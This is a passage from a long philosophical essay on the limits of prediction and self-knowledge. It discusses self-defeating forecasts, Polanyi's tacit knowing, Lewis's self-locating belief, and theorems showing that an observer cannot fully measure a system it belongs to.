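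In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that someone determined to do the opposite of any forecast shown to him will defeat even a forecaster who knows everything about him. Takács describes a device, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton, that does the same with a simple circuit. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. By 11:59 a superintelligent forecaster must press a button if it predicts blue, or leave the button alone if it predicts red. The circuit detects whether the button was pressed and lights the bulb that wasn't predicted, so the forecaster can't give a correct answer even though it knows exactly how the circuit works.

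Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, identify three conditions that together produce the paradox. The forecaster is part of the same world as the thing it predicts, the forecast reaches that thing, and the thing responds by doing the opposite. If we write 1 for blue and 0 for red, a correct forecast P must equal the event E, but the circuit ensures that E = 1 − P. Neither value of P satisfies both equations. If any of the three conditions is removed, the paradox disappears. An observer who never touches the button can write in a notebook "it will press the button, and the red bulb will light", and be right about both.

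This supports the usual defence of determinism, which is that an outcome can be determined even if no forecast of it can be both delivered and true. Determinism here means that the state of the box, the button and the forecaster at 11:00 settles which bulb lights at noon. That does not imply that someone can correctly announce the colour using the button that decides it. The forecaster already has the information that pressing gives red and not pressing gives blue, so the problem is not a lack of information.

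### Forecasts that come true when published

A forecaster can publish a correct forecast even though people react to it, provided that their reaction varies continuously with the number published. Herbert Simon showed this in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*, both in 1954, eleven years before Scriven's paper. The example of the contrarian therefore does not mean that every forecast will go wrong once people react to it.

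Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *p* of the share of the vote that a candidate will win. Some of her supporters stay at home if she looks safe, so the share she actually wins is f(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.4*p*. If he publishes 80 per cent, she gets 0.8 − 0.32 = 48 per cent. If he had published 48 per cent, she would have got 60.8, and if he had published 60.8, she would have got 55.68. He can skip all this by looking for a fixed point, a forecast that the voters' reaction returns unchanged:

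*p* = 0.8 − 0.4*p*, so 1.4*p* = 0.8, so *p* = 4/7, or about 0.571.

He publishes 57.1 per cent, the voters react to it, and she gets 57.1 per cent.

In this example the corrections converge on the correct forecast, because each error is only 0.4 times the size of the one before. Corrections do not always converge. With f(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 80 per cent produces 20 and a forecast of 20 produces 80, so the pollster could go on correcting for ever, even though a forecast of 50 per cent would have been right. This bears out Fink's suspicion about Popper, because an endless series of corrections does not show that there is no correct forecast.

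Continuity is enough because both the forecast and the result lie between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0 the result can't be below the forecast, and at *p* = 1 it can't be above it. If the result changes without jumps as *p* goes from 0 to 1, it has to equal the forecast for at least one value of *p*. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose a contrarian's response is 1 to any forecast below one half and 0 to any other. The response never equals the forecast, so there is no fixed point. It jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, exactly where it would have had to meet the forecast. If the contrarian instead tossed a fair coin on seeing a forecast of exactly one half, that forecast would give the correct probability. Reflective oracles, a much later device for agents that predict one another, use randomness in a similar way. This solution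 doesn't work for Holton's button, because the forecaster can only press it or not press it.

The theorem guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, but the pollster has to know how voters will react to find it. There may also be several correct forecasts. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to, either "hardly anyone will withdraw" or "nearly everyone will withdraw" can come true once published, so whoever publishes the forecast partly chooses what happens.

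### Self-prediction and the outside forecaster

Recent papers disagree about whether the contrarian reveals a deep limit on prediction or only a problem with disclosing predictions. Takács thinks the limit is deep and comes from self-prediction. In her example, a man called Peter has a computer that calculates his next decision from the laws of nature and the complete state of his brain. He reads the prediction before he acts. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes him, and any new calculation would need correcting for the same reason. Takács concludes that Peter can never read a prediction that already accounts for the effect of reading it.

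But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If the screen shows "tea" and he still wants tea after reading it, the prediction was correct and he knew his decision in advance. This depends on his response having a fixed point, a prediction he would still fulfil after reading it, and the argument does not rule that out. Fink suggests that a person who knew her own decision in this way could put the knowledge out of her mind for a while and go on weighing the reasons, though he admits that such a stream of consciousness may seem a little schizophrenic.

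Gijsbers (2023), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, makes a more serious argument, because it is meant to apply to outside forecasters as well. According to Takács, who defends the argument, Gijsbers holds that keeping a forecast secret does not protect it if the subject can run the forecaster's method. A contrarian could then calculate the forecast and do the opposite. The argument has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem, and it applies whether the forecaster is a physical machine or a disembodied demon, as long as the subject can also carry out the forecaster's procedure. Rummens replied in 2024 that the argument is a formal construction with little bearing on physical agents such as people.

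Turing's theorem limits what outsiders can predict about whether a program will ever stop, but the contrarian has to act by noon. An outsider with a copy of the contrarian and plenty of time can run the copy until its clock reaches noon and see what it does. To defeat this method, the contrarian would have to run a copy of itself, which would run another copy, and so on, and it would still be calculating when noon arrived. It would then do whatever its program does when time runs out, which the outsider would already have seen the copy do.

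## Polanyi's from-to account of knowing and what an outside observer misses, 1958 to 1979

An outsider who runs a copy of the contrarian can find out what it will do. Polanyi thought that someone could predict every movement of a person's atoms and still miss what the events in her body mean to her. At the Manchester seminar in 1949 he had said only that using symbols depends on acts that no formal system contains. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that a thing loses its meaning when we switch our attention to it, although he later admitted that he had not explained why. In papers of 1962 and 1966 he explained this loss by proposing that people are aware of things in two different ways.

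### Relying on one thing while attending to another

Someone who feels her way in the dark with a stick for the first time notices it jerking against her palm. With practice, she stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip of the stick touching the kerb. She still relies on the pressure in her hand to feel the kerb, but she now attends to the kerb. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, called awareness of what one attends to focal and awareness of what one relies on subsidiary. She attends from the pressure to the kerb, which is what the pressure means to her.

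Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, found the same from-to relation in ordinary sight. When you move your hand in front of your face, its image in your eye keeps changing in size and shape, but you see one hand of constant size because you rely on clues from the rest of the scene, your eye muscles and the balance organ in your inner ear. Looking through a pinhole in a sheet of paper removes some of these clues, so a finger seen this way seems to swell as it moves closer.

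You could look directly at the things the paper hides, but you can't directly experience your eye muscles contracting. Polanyi therefore refused to equate subsidiary awareness with unconscious awareness. A skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, though he couldn't tell you how he keeps his balance. His awareness of his legs is subsidiary because he relies on it to attend to something else.

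Polanyi called this kind of reliance indwelling. We dwell most in our own bodies, because the body is the only collection of things we know almost entirely by relying on them. A practised user also comes to dwell in the stick, and a reader dwells in words.

The from-to relation is easy to disturb. If you say the word "table" twenty times and attend to the sound and the movements of your lips, the meaning fades. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may be unable to keep playing. Polanyi thought the conflict was logical, because attending to a thing exclusively in itself means no longer relying on it. He allowed in 1966 that established meanings are tenacious and hardly ever lost completely.

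### The bicycle rule

Cycling was Polanyi's favourite example of something we know how to do but cannot tell. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers to the left, and the curve pushes her upright again. Suppose that she leans at an angle θ, travels at speed *v* and follows a curve of radius *r*, and that *g* is the strength of gravity. The push from the curve exactly cancels the pull of gravity when

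*v*²/*r* = *g* tan θ.

For small angles, tan θ is nearly equal to θ measured in radians, so *r* = *v*²/(*g*θ). At 5 metres per second, with a lean of 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees), the right radius is 25/(9.8 × 0.1), or about 25.5 metres. If she leans twice as far, she needs a curve of half that radius.

Polanyi gave this rule, without the constant, and said it is useless to a learner unless she knows it tacitly. She can't measure her lean and work out a radius before she falls off. He gave a similar example of a man wearing spectacles that swap left and right. The man knows he only has to swap the two sides back, but he is helpless for days and then learns to see normally without knowing how. Polanyi concluded that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because somebody has to understand and apply it.

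The philosopher Charles Lowney notes in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011) that the sociologist Harry Collins found it ironic that Polanyi used cycling as an example of knowledge we cannot tell, then printed the formula for it a few pages later. Polanyi had already answered that motion studies can reveal how a performer does something, but that she knew how to do it before anyone made the study. This is a good defence of the claim that people know more than they can tell, but it also means that an outsider may be able to describe the part they cannot.

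The rule accurately describes, from the outside, something the cyclist does, but it is no use to the cyclist, who can read the formula, correctly believe it and still fall off. The road-builders' map is also no use to the people it describes, but that is because they would make it false by reading it.

### The shock syllables

Polanyi thought that psychologists had confirmed his account experimentally. In experiments published in 1949 and 1951, Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables, some of which they had paired with electric shocks. As Polanyi tells it, the subjects came to anticipate a shock when a shock syllable appeared, but could not identify those syllables. The experimenters measured anticipation by the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat. Even when subjects named the wrong syllable, their conductance tended to be higher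 if the syllable shown was a shock syllable. Lazarus and McCleary called this "subception". For Polanyi, the subjects attended from the syllables to the shock, which had become the syllables' meaning.

The psychologist Charles Eriksen disputed this interpretation. A subject who glimpses part of a syllable might narrow ten possibilities down to two. If both are shock syllables, she has reason to expect a shock and sweat, but she will still name the wrong one half the time. In 1953 the psychologists Bricker and Chapanis found that people who had guessed wrongly did better than chance on a second guess, so they had seen more than their first answers showed.

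In 1960, Eriksen accepted that the subception effect occurred, but he found no convincing evidence that people can discriminate between stimuli too faint for them to tell apart in words. Polanyi's statement that Eriksen ended the controversy by confirming subception is therefore misleading.

The evidence has not become much stronger since. In 2020 the psychologists Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 articles on whether people can learn to fear a signal without being aware that it predicts something unpleasant. The better studies were less likely to report such learning, and the reviewers concluded that there was no convincing evidence for it. There is better evidence that people can acquire a skill without remembering practising it. In the 1960s Brenda Milner reported that Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery, got better over three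 days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. But he could see the star, so his case doesn't show that people can learn from signals they are unaware of.

Polanyi's theory did not depend on subception. He held that subsidiary awareness can be conscious, and said that he relied so much on the shock experiments only because he already had richer evidence from the psychology of perception. His theory requires only that people can rely on things without being able to say what they are, as face recognition shows they can. British police in his day had a set of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

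Polanyi also cited an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. The outside observers could therefore say exactly what the subjects were doing when the subjects themselves could not.

### The physiologist and the seeing man

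In Polanyi's central example, a physiologist has completely mapped what happens in the eyes and brain of a man who is looking at something. Polanyi asks why these observations do not make the physiologist see what the man sees. He answers that the physiologist looks at the events in the man's brain, while the man attends from them to what they mean to him. If the man is watching a red ball two metres away, he relies on the events in his visual system to see it, just as the woman with the stick relies on the pressure in her palm. The physiologist relies on events in his own brain to see the man's brain.

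Polanyi says that if the man watched his own nervous system in a mirror, he would see no more there than the physiologist does. Looking at the events instead of relying on them takes away part of their meaning, whoever does the looking. Polanyi called this alienation, but he thought the physiologist still understood the events as a mechanism of vision.

Polanyi illustrates this by imagining one person admiring the moons of Jupiter through a telescope while a second person watches him use it and observes the laws of optics. I think the comparison favours the second person more than Polanyi intended. If the main lens has a focal length of 1,000 millimetres and the eyepiece one of 20, the telescope magnifies 50 times. Jupiter's moon Callisto can be about a sixth of a degree from the planet, so the second person can calculate that the two will appear about 8 degrees apart through the telescope.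 He can work out what the first person sees without seeing it himself. He could also take a turn at the eyepiece, which the physiologist cannot do with another man's brain.

In a footnote to the 1962 paper, Polanyi denied that inside and outside experience are two different kinds. A physiologist understands organs by what they do for a living creature, which is already an inside view compared with a bare chart of the body's physics and chemistry. Polanyi proposed a continuous range of indwelling, with the man's awareness of his own neural processes far up the range and the physiologist's observation of them much lower. Astronomers also dwell in what they study, though less deeply than someone trying to understand a person or a work of art. On this view, the physiologist's knowledge differs from the man's in degree, and there is no dividing line in principle between what an insider can know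 and what an outsider can know.

The same paper sets aside the question of how conscious experience arises from neural processes. Polanyi assumed that the man has conscious experiences and tried to explain why they seem to be about a ball in the room rather than about his brain.

### Levels and boundary conditions

Polanyi believed that the two kinds of awareness correspond to two levels in the things we know. The laws of physics determine how matter will move from a given arrangement, but they leave the arrangement open. The same laws apply to a watch and to the lump of metal left after melting it down. Physicists call the features that the laws leave open boundary conditions, and Polanyi argued that the principles of watchmaking control them without breaking any physical law. He found a series of such levels in a speech, where the speaker uses voice to produce words, words to make sentences,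 sentences to create a style, and style to convey ideas. Each level leaves some features open for the next to control. You can't derive a vocabulary from phonetics, or good style from grammar. He thought the series in living things ran from physics and chemistry up to responsible human choice.

Polanyi concluded that someone with a complete list of a steam engine's atoms and the laws of physics could not tell that it was a steam engine, or whether it was broken. He is right that the laws alone don't settle this. But someone with the complete list also knows how the atoms are arranged, and she can calculate whether the piston will move. To call the engine broken, she needs to know what it is for as well.

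Polanyi's example of entropy shows what kind of knowledge an outside observer needs. Entropy depends on how many exact arrangements fit a rough description. If four coins have landed heads, heads, tails, tails, that exact description fits one arrangement, and the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The rougher description "two heads" fits six arrangements, and its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Polanyi argued that someone who knew the exact position of every atom would therefore have no use for entropy. But a person who knows how each coin landed can count the six arrangements once somebody tells her we are interested in the number of heads. She already has all the facts about the coins and only needs to know which of the many ways of grouping the arrangements we care about.

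Polanyi seems to have accepted at least once that a higher form can itself be specified in terms of its lower-level particulars, even though our knowledge of it cannot. Gulick quotes the passage, from *Personal Knowledge*, in *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo-Polanyianism*, and adds that Polanyi did not always keep to this modest position. In any case, Polanyi's levels can't explain what an observer misses about knowers in particular, because watches have levels too.

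### Testing the inference

Polanyi's logical conflict applies to one person at one time. It doesn't prevent another person, or the same person at another time, from describing what she relied on. A pianist who can't play while attending to her fingers can watch them on film the next day, and a student in the front row can watch them during the concert. When someone says a word twenty times and it loses its meaning for her, it keeps its meaning for everyone else in the room, and she gets it back a few minutes later.

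Polanyi objected that motion studies are always incomplete, because anyone who learns the fragments of a skill must still discover the knack of coordinating them. However, a description can be complete and still be a poor way to teach. The bicycle rule describes coordination, but it helps a learner no more than a list of muscles would.

He was also right that no instruction can make us see a pair of stereoscopic photographs as one solid scene. Neither photograph shows the depth that we see when we combine them, so the pair is a good example of what he called joint meaning. But we can calculate the depth. If two cameras with a focal length of 50 millimetres stand 60 millimetres apart, and an object's image is shifted by 1.5 millimetres between the two photographs, the object is 50 × 60 / 1.5 = 2,000 millimetres away. A surveyor who is blind in one eye can do this calculation, even though she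 will never see the scene in depth.

Polanyi explains well that the physiologist does not see the ball because he isn't relying on the man's nerves. But this doesn't mean that the physiologist's description leaves out a fact. A book about a bicycle ride doesn't carry its reader down the road, and that doesn't make the book incomplete. The physiologist could write that the man sees a red ball, that he relies on signals from his eye muscles to judge its size, and that he isn't attending to those signals. The description would then include the from-to relation. Polanyi's own papers describe many such cases in other people, including skiers, pianists and the subjects of Hefferline's experiment.

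Someone could reply that the notes still omit what it is like to see red. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known version of this objection in 1982. He imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis answered that she doesn't learn a fact but acquires abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. The from-to account doesn't contradict their answer, and Polanyi's view that understanding resembles a skill fits it rather well. To show that the physiologist has missed a fact, a follower of Polanyi would need a separate argument about conscious experience, the subject Polanyi set aside.

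### Two replies on Polanyi's behalf

Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, makes the best case that no description of a person's clues can ever be complete. Whenever we examine the clues we were relying on, we have to rely on other clues to do so. We therefore always miss some, and can always investigate further.

This is a real regress, similar to the one Polanyi found in formal systems, but it proves less than Lowney needs. It shows that every description leaves out something its author relied on, not that there is something nobody could ever describe. When the physiologist describes the man, he relies on clues from his own eyes, brain and training, but he can leave these out without leaving a gap in his account of the man. Omitting them leaves a gap only if he is describing himself, because they are then part of his subject. The regress therefore limits what a knower can include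 in a self-model, but does not limit an outside description in the same way.

The other reply is that observers need to understand the whole before they can pick out the relevant parts. Polanyi used this against behaviourism, the attempt to study psychology through measurable behaviour alone. He complained that Pavlov's followers equated eating with expecting to eat because both make an animal salivate. He argued that nobody could tell which movements belong to a mental process without first recognising the mind at work in them. Brain research gives him some support, since scientists who use brain scans to work out what someone is looking at usually start with scans of people looking at known pictures.

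Polanyi thought that outside observers often succeed in finding a description of a knower. He wrote that chess players enter into a master's thought by repeating the games he played, and that a novice gets the feel of a master's skill by mentally combining the master's movements as the master does. He called this dwelling in someone's actions "from outside". He denied that anyone could get to know a mind by listing pieces of behaviour without understanding them.

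### Collins and MacKay on who cannot tell

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins asked which kinds of tacit knowledge someone could in principle make explicit. In his reply to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal, he said that he saw no real puzzle in a piece of knowledge being tacit at one moment and explicit at another. He divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but happen not to. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that someone else needs to be told. Much of what Collins's early subjects knew about building a new type of laser was like this.
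- Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Cycling belongs here, and so would the seeing man's reliance on his eye muscles. Collins thinks that scientists can in principle explain all of it.
- Collective tacit knowledge depends on the customs and judgement of a society. Collins thinks that nobody can make it explicit, as far as we can foresee, though he allows that a genius might one day explain it.

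Stephen Henry, a doctor who reviewed the book, gives medical examples. A doctor who is running late may fail to notice that his patient is annoyed. A patient can't say exactly when her rash began if its onset depends on tiny changes in temperature and antibodies, though a machine might measure them. Any set of rules for diagnosing rashes relies on people knowing when a rash is bad enough to see a doctor.

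Both men agree that the three kinds feel the same to the person who has them, so it is hard to infer much from someone's inability to explain what they know. A cyclist who can't explain how she stays upright can't know from the inside whether she has met a limit on all description, met a limit of her own body, or missed something a friend could easily point out.

Collins may have drawn the line between somatic and collective knowledge in the wrong place. Lowney points out that Collins thought driving through traffic required social knowledge that no computer could have, but self-driving cars now drive through traffic. Lowney thinks this shows the danger of defending human knowledge by naming tasks that machines will never do, not that Collins was wrong about the importance of social knowledge.

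In a two-page note, *The Mechanics of "Tacit Knowing"*, MacKay (1974) argued that a general-purpose mechanism for pursuing goals would itself show signs of tacit knowledge. He was replying to people who had inferred from Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell that no mechanism could reproduce human thought. The mechanism MacKay described would represent its world by how things constrain its actions and plans, and it could handle information it could not put into words. He therefore suggested that programs that copy only the thinking people can report are inadequate models of intelligence.

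For example, an engineer could build a robot that tightens its grip whenever an object starts to slip. After enough practice, the robot holds eggs and bottles differently. It relies on its grip settings every time it picks something up, but it can't report them if the engineer hasn't connected them to the part that produces speech. The engineer can read the settings from the robot's memory and write them down. The robot's inability to report them results from how its parts are connected and doesn't limit the engineer. This case is much easier for an outsider than MacKay's earlier case of the secret forecast, because the robot could accept the description it lacks without making it false.

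### Do neural networks bear Polanyi out?

Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of these connections until the network gives good answers. Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, calls the networks' recent success "a strong validation" of Polanyi. He sees the inputs as clues and the output as their joint meaning. He compares training a network to coaching a martial artist, who repeats a punch for months before he suddenly gets the power of his hips into it.

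A very small network shows what is right about the comparison. It has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and its output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. Between the inputs and the output there are two hidden units. A is 1 if at least one input is 1, B is 1 only if both are, and the output is A − B:

| First input | Second input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
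| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, knowing only one input doesn't help you predict the output. When the first input is 1, for instance, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together, the two inputs determine the output. So the parts have a joint meaning that disappears when you look at them one at a time, as Polanyi said of the parts of a face, but the table still describes the network completely.

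Large networks have billions of connections, and nobody can write a table like this for them. Lowney treats the obscurity of their hidden units as similar to the unspecifiable clues in human knowing. However, anyone who has the file can list the strength of every connection, but they usually can't say in ordinary terms why the network gave a particular answer. This is closer to Polanyi's example of a frog, which nobody could recognise from even a complete chart of its atoms.

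Lowney is right about one part of the history. Polanyi complained that the cyberneticists assumed mental processes consist of explicitly identifiable steps, which a computer can therefore reproduce. Nobody has written down adequate rules for recognising a face, and neural networks learned to recognise faces without them. That supports Polanyi against anyone who expected to program intelligence by writing out all its rules. But it also weakens his case against the computer, because the programmer didn't need to be able to state the rules.

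Collins argues that if a network runs on an ordinary digital computer, its behavior must be explicable step by step. Lowney answers that even a simple machine, such as a sieve, is irreducible in Polanyi's sense, because physics alone doesn't identify its purpose. But if a sieve is irreducible, irreducibility cannot be what an observer misses about a knower. Lowney therefore has to rely on indwelling. He says living things dwell in their clues and experience what the clues mean, whereas present AI systems only manipulate representations whose meaning comes overwhelmingly from people.

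Lowney gives no test for this difference. Polanyi explained indwelling as relying on some things in order to attend to others, and Lowney grants that networks imitate this structure but thinks they lack experience. He may be right, and he leaves open whether some future machine could have it. But the from-to structure can't show that networks lack experience if things without experience can have the same structure.

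### Lewis's two gods

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis identified another gap in outside descriptions, which doesn't depend on attention or on what experience is like. He imagined a world with two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which possible world he lives in, and so knows every fact about it. Lewis argued that each could still fail to know which god he is. He suggested that they might both see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are seeing it from.

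More facts about the world would not help the gods. Suppose one of them thinks he is equally likely to live on either mountain. By Bayes' law, new evidence can change these odds only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. A sentence such as "the god on the tallest mountain has a beard" is true or false regardless of which god reads it. The odds therefore stay at one to one however many such facts he learns, unless he can also discover whether he himself has a beard.

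The god lacks self-locating knowledge, the kind that the "you are here" arrow provides on a shopping centre map. Lewis concluded that to believe something is fundamentally to ascribe a property to oneself, rather than to stand in a relation to facts about the world. Each god correctly ascribes to himself the property of living in a world with two such gods, but can't yet ascribe to himself that of living on the tallest mountain.

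Polanyi's physiologist knows everything about the man's brain but does not see the ball. Lewis's two gods might see everything, and understand what all of it means, without either knowing which god he is. An outsider describing their world has no corresponding problem. She can record where each god lives and that each is unsure who he is. Her account omits no fact by leaving out the sentence "you live on the tallest mountain", because that sentence is true when she says it to one god and false when she says it to the other.

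Two warehouse robots could face the same problem. Suppose a technician gives each robot an accurate live plan of the building showing where both robots are. A robot can normally find itself on the plan by raising an arm and seeing which robot moves. But if the two robots run the same program in identical rooms, both will raise the same arm at the same moment, so neither will know which room it is in.

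## Proofs that an observer cannot measure or infer everything about a system containing it, from 1995

Each of Lewis's two gods knows every fact about his world but not his own place in it, and a physical observer will usually know much less. Thomas Breuer (1995), then at Cambridge, proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. He stated the result for both classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random. Popper had argued in 1950 that a machine cannot fully predict its own future, but Breuer's theorem limits what an observer can learn even about the present.

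### Breuer's theorem

Suppose that an observer, such as a robot with a camera, is part of a larger system, such as the building it moves around in. The theorem uses four terms:

- The **system states** are all the states that the whole system, including the observer, could be in at a given moment.
- The **observer states** are all the states that the observer could be in. Anything the observer remembers or displays is part of its state.
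- The **restriction**, R, takes a system state and ignores everything outside the observer. If the system is in state *s*, the observer is in state R(*s*).
- The **inference map**, θ, goes in the other direction. If the observer is in state *a*, then θ(*a*) is the set of system states that it can conclude the system might be in.

The observer's conclusions have to be consistent with its own state. A system state includes the state of the observer, so if an observer in state *a* concludes that the system might be in *s*, then R(*s*) must equal *a*. Breuer also assumes that at least two different system states, *s* and *t*, have the same restriction, so that R(*s*) = R(*t*). The proof then takes four steps:

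1. To distinguish *s* from *t*, the observer needs a state *a* from which it concludes that the system might be in *s* but not in *t*, and a state *b* from which it concludes the reverse.
2. By consistency, R(*s*) = *a* and R(*t*) = *b*.
3. But R(*s*) = R(*t*), so *a* and *b* are the same state.
4. The observer would therefore have to draw two contradictory conclusions from one state, which is impossible.

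The proof compares two possible states at a single moment, regardless of how the system reached them, so the theorem holds whether the laws are deterministic or random. The theorem also doesn't depend on what a state consists of. In classical physics, a state lists the positions and velocities of all the particles, and the restriction keeps the entries for the observer's own particles. In quantum physics, a state gives the probabilities of measurement results, and the usual restriction, called the partial trace, keeps the probabilities for measurements on the observer alone.

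### A world of three bits

A three-bit world shows how much depends on the assumption that two system states have the same restriction. The observer is the first two bits, so it has four possible states, while the world has eight.

| Observer's bits | Possible worlds, with no law | Possible world, with the exclusive-or law |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 | 000 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 | 101 |
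| 11 | 110 or 111 | 110 |

In the middle column, each observer state is compatible with two worlds, so an observer in state 01 can't tell 010 from 011, as Breuer's theorem requires.

Now suppose a law of nature makes the third bit the exclusive-or of the other two, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Only four worlds are now possible, and each puts the observer in a different state. As in the earlier 20-bit world whose outer bits had to match the agent's memory, an observer that knows the law can work out the entire world from its own bits. The only change is that no two possible worlds have the same restriction, so the theorem must assume that some do, and not just that the observer is part of a larger system.

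No known law ties a person's state to the state of everything else in this way, although conservation laws do so to a small extent. If the total momentum of a closed system is zero, an observer that knows its own momentum also knows the combined momentum of everything else. Breuer's assumption is therefore very plausible for real observers, but it is a claim about physics that does not follow from logic alone.

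The history of a system can rule out states too. Suppose there is no exclusive-or law, and the observer measures the third bit by flipping its own second bit whenever the third bit is 1. If the second bit was certainly 0 beforehand, the only possible states afterwards are 000, 011, 100 and 111. The observer can tell these apart, so it has learned the third bit. If its second bit was equally likely to have started as 0 or 1, all eight states are still possible and it has learned nothing. To measure something, an observer needs an instrument whose starting state it knows, and it can't check that state by looking at its two bits afterwards.

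### An observer entangled with what it measures

Breuer also concluded that in quantum physics an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system. These correlations, which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen discussed in 1935, belong to the two systems jointly, and measurements on either system alone do not reveal them.

For example, let the observer be a single quantum bit, or qubit, which has interacted with another qubit outside it. The pair could be in either of these states:

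(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 or (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2.

Measuring the observer's qubit alone is equally likely to give 0 or 1 in either state, and every other measurement of that qubit alone also has the same probabilities in both states. The two states have the same restriction, so the observer can't distinguish them.

An outsider can distinguish them with a joint measurement on both qubits, written X⊗X, which always gives +1 for the state with the plus sign and −1 for the state with the minus sign. For an ordinary mixture, in which the pair is 00 half the time and 11 the other half, the results average 0. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* describes an outside measurement of this kind and explains that the observer inside cannot make it directly, because it is incompatible with the observer's measurement of its own record.

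There is some dispute about what the inside observer would notice in a single run. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* points out that Breuer's theorem does not determine the restriction, and that he assumed the partial trace was the right one. On that assumption, the observer could tell an entangled pair from an ordinary mixture, because its state would be indefinite when the pair is entangled but definitely 0 or definitely 1 in a single run of the mixture. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) derives a different restriction, on which the observer gets a definite random result in both cases and can't tell them apart. The general theorem is unaffected, because it applies to whichever states have the same restriction.

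In *The Embedded-Observer No-Go Theorem*, a self-published paper without peer review, Materov (2026) claims that an observer entangled with the rest of a closed quantum system cannot both reconstruct the state of the whole from its own data and evolve by a fixed law of its own. The first part of the claim generalises the two-qubit example, but it allows the observer only its own data. An observer that also knew the laws and the starting state of the whole could calculate the rest, much as the three-bit observer does with the exclusive-or law.

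Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation proposed by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, includes the principle that nothing can measure itself. In this interpretation, a system has a quantum state only in relation to another system. Rovelli has claimed that the principle follows from certain impossibility theorems, but *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that others have challenged this claim and adopts the principle as an axiom instead.

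Breuer's theorem does not show that there are things an observer can't find out about itself. If the system is simply the observer, restricting a state to the observer leaves it unchanged. Different states then have different restrictions, so the theorem does not apply and we need a different proof.

### A property the observer always gets wrong

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, gave a diagonal argument for this. When an observer in state *m* examines a system in state *s*, its answer, *o*(*s*, *m*), is yes or no. The state *m* includes the observer's whole setup, even which property it is testing for. A property is classical if a test for it has a predetermined answer, so that the system definitely has or definitely lacks it. The observer can observe a property perfectly if one of its own states would give the right answer for every state of the system.

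Now let the observer examine itself. The simplest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. An observer in state *m* that examines itself gives the answer *o*(*m*, *m*).
2. Let D be the property of answering no in this situation. So *m* has D if and only if *o*(*m*, *m*) is no. This is a classical property, because the answer in each state is either yes or no.
3. Suppose that the observer could observe D perfectly by getting into some state *d*. Then for every state *s*, *o*(*s*, *d*) is yes if and only if *s* has D.
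4. This must also hold when *s* is *d* itself. So *o*(*d*, *d*) is yes if and only if *d* has D, which means if and only if *o*(*d*, *d*) is no.
5. That is a contradiction, so the observer has no state in which it observes D perfectly.

This is the same construction as the reversed diagonal in the table of four programs, with the observer's states in place of the programs. Complete knowledge of its own state would tell the observer whether it has D, so no observer can observe its own state perfectly.

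Aerts reached the same conclusion using a more complicated property, namely whether the observer is a perfect observer of some other property. His proof has a weak step, in which he infers that an observer is perfect from the fact that it correctly reports whether it is perfect. A faulty kitchen scale with a working fault light correctly reports that it is faulty but still gives the wrong weight. The version with D doesn't need this step.

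D is a rather artificial property, since it is defined by the observer's own answers. The argument does not rule out a robot measuring its battery level. Aerts accepts that a second observer could check the first one without paradox, but he also concludes that some measurement results must be uncertain in reality and not just in what people know. This doesn't follow, because every state of the first observer either has D or lacks it, and the second observer can find out which.

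Svozil applies the diagonal argument to measurements that disturb what they measure. He assumes that measuring a property always changes it, so the disturbance has no fixed point. He notes that in classical physics an experimenter could make the disturbance as small as she liked by using a very light instrument on a very heavy object. Quantum mechanics limits how small the disturbance can be, because every interaction exchanges at least one quantum.

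But an observer can often allow for a disturbance it knows about. If an instrument always flips the bit it reads, you can get the bit's present value by writing down the opposite of the reading. This fails only if you write the answer in that same bit, which is the problem the warehouse robot has with its plan.

### Wolpert's inference devices

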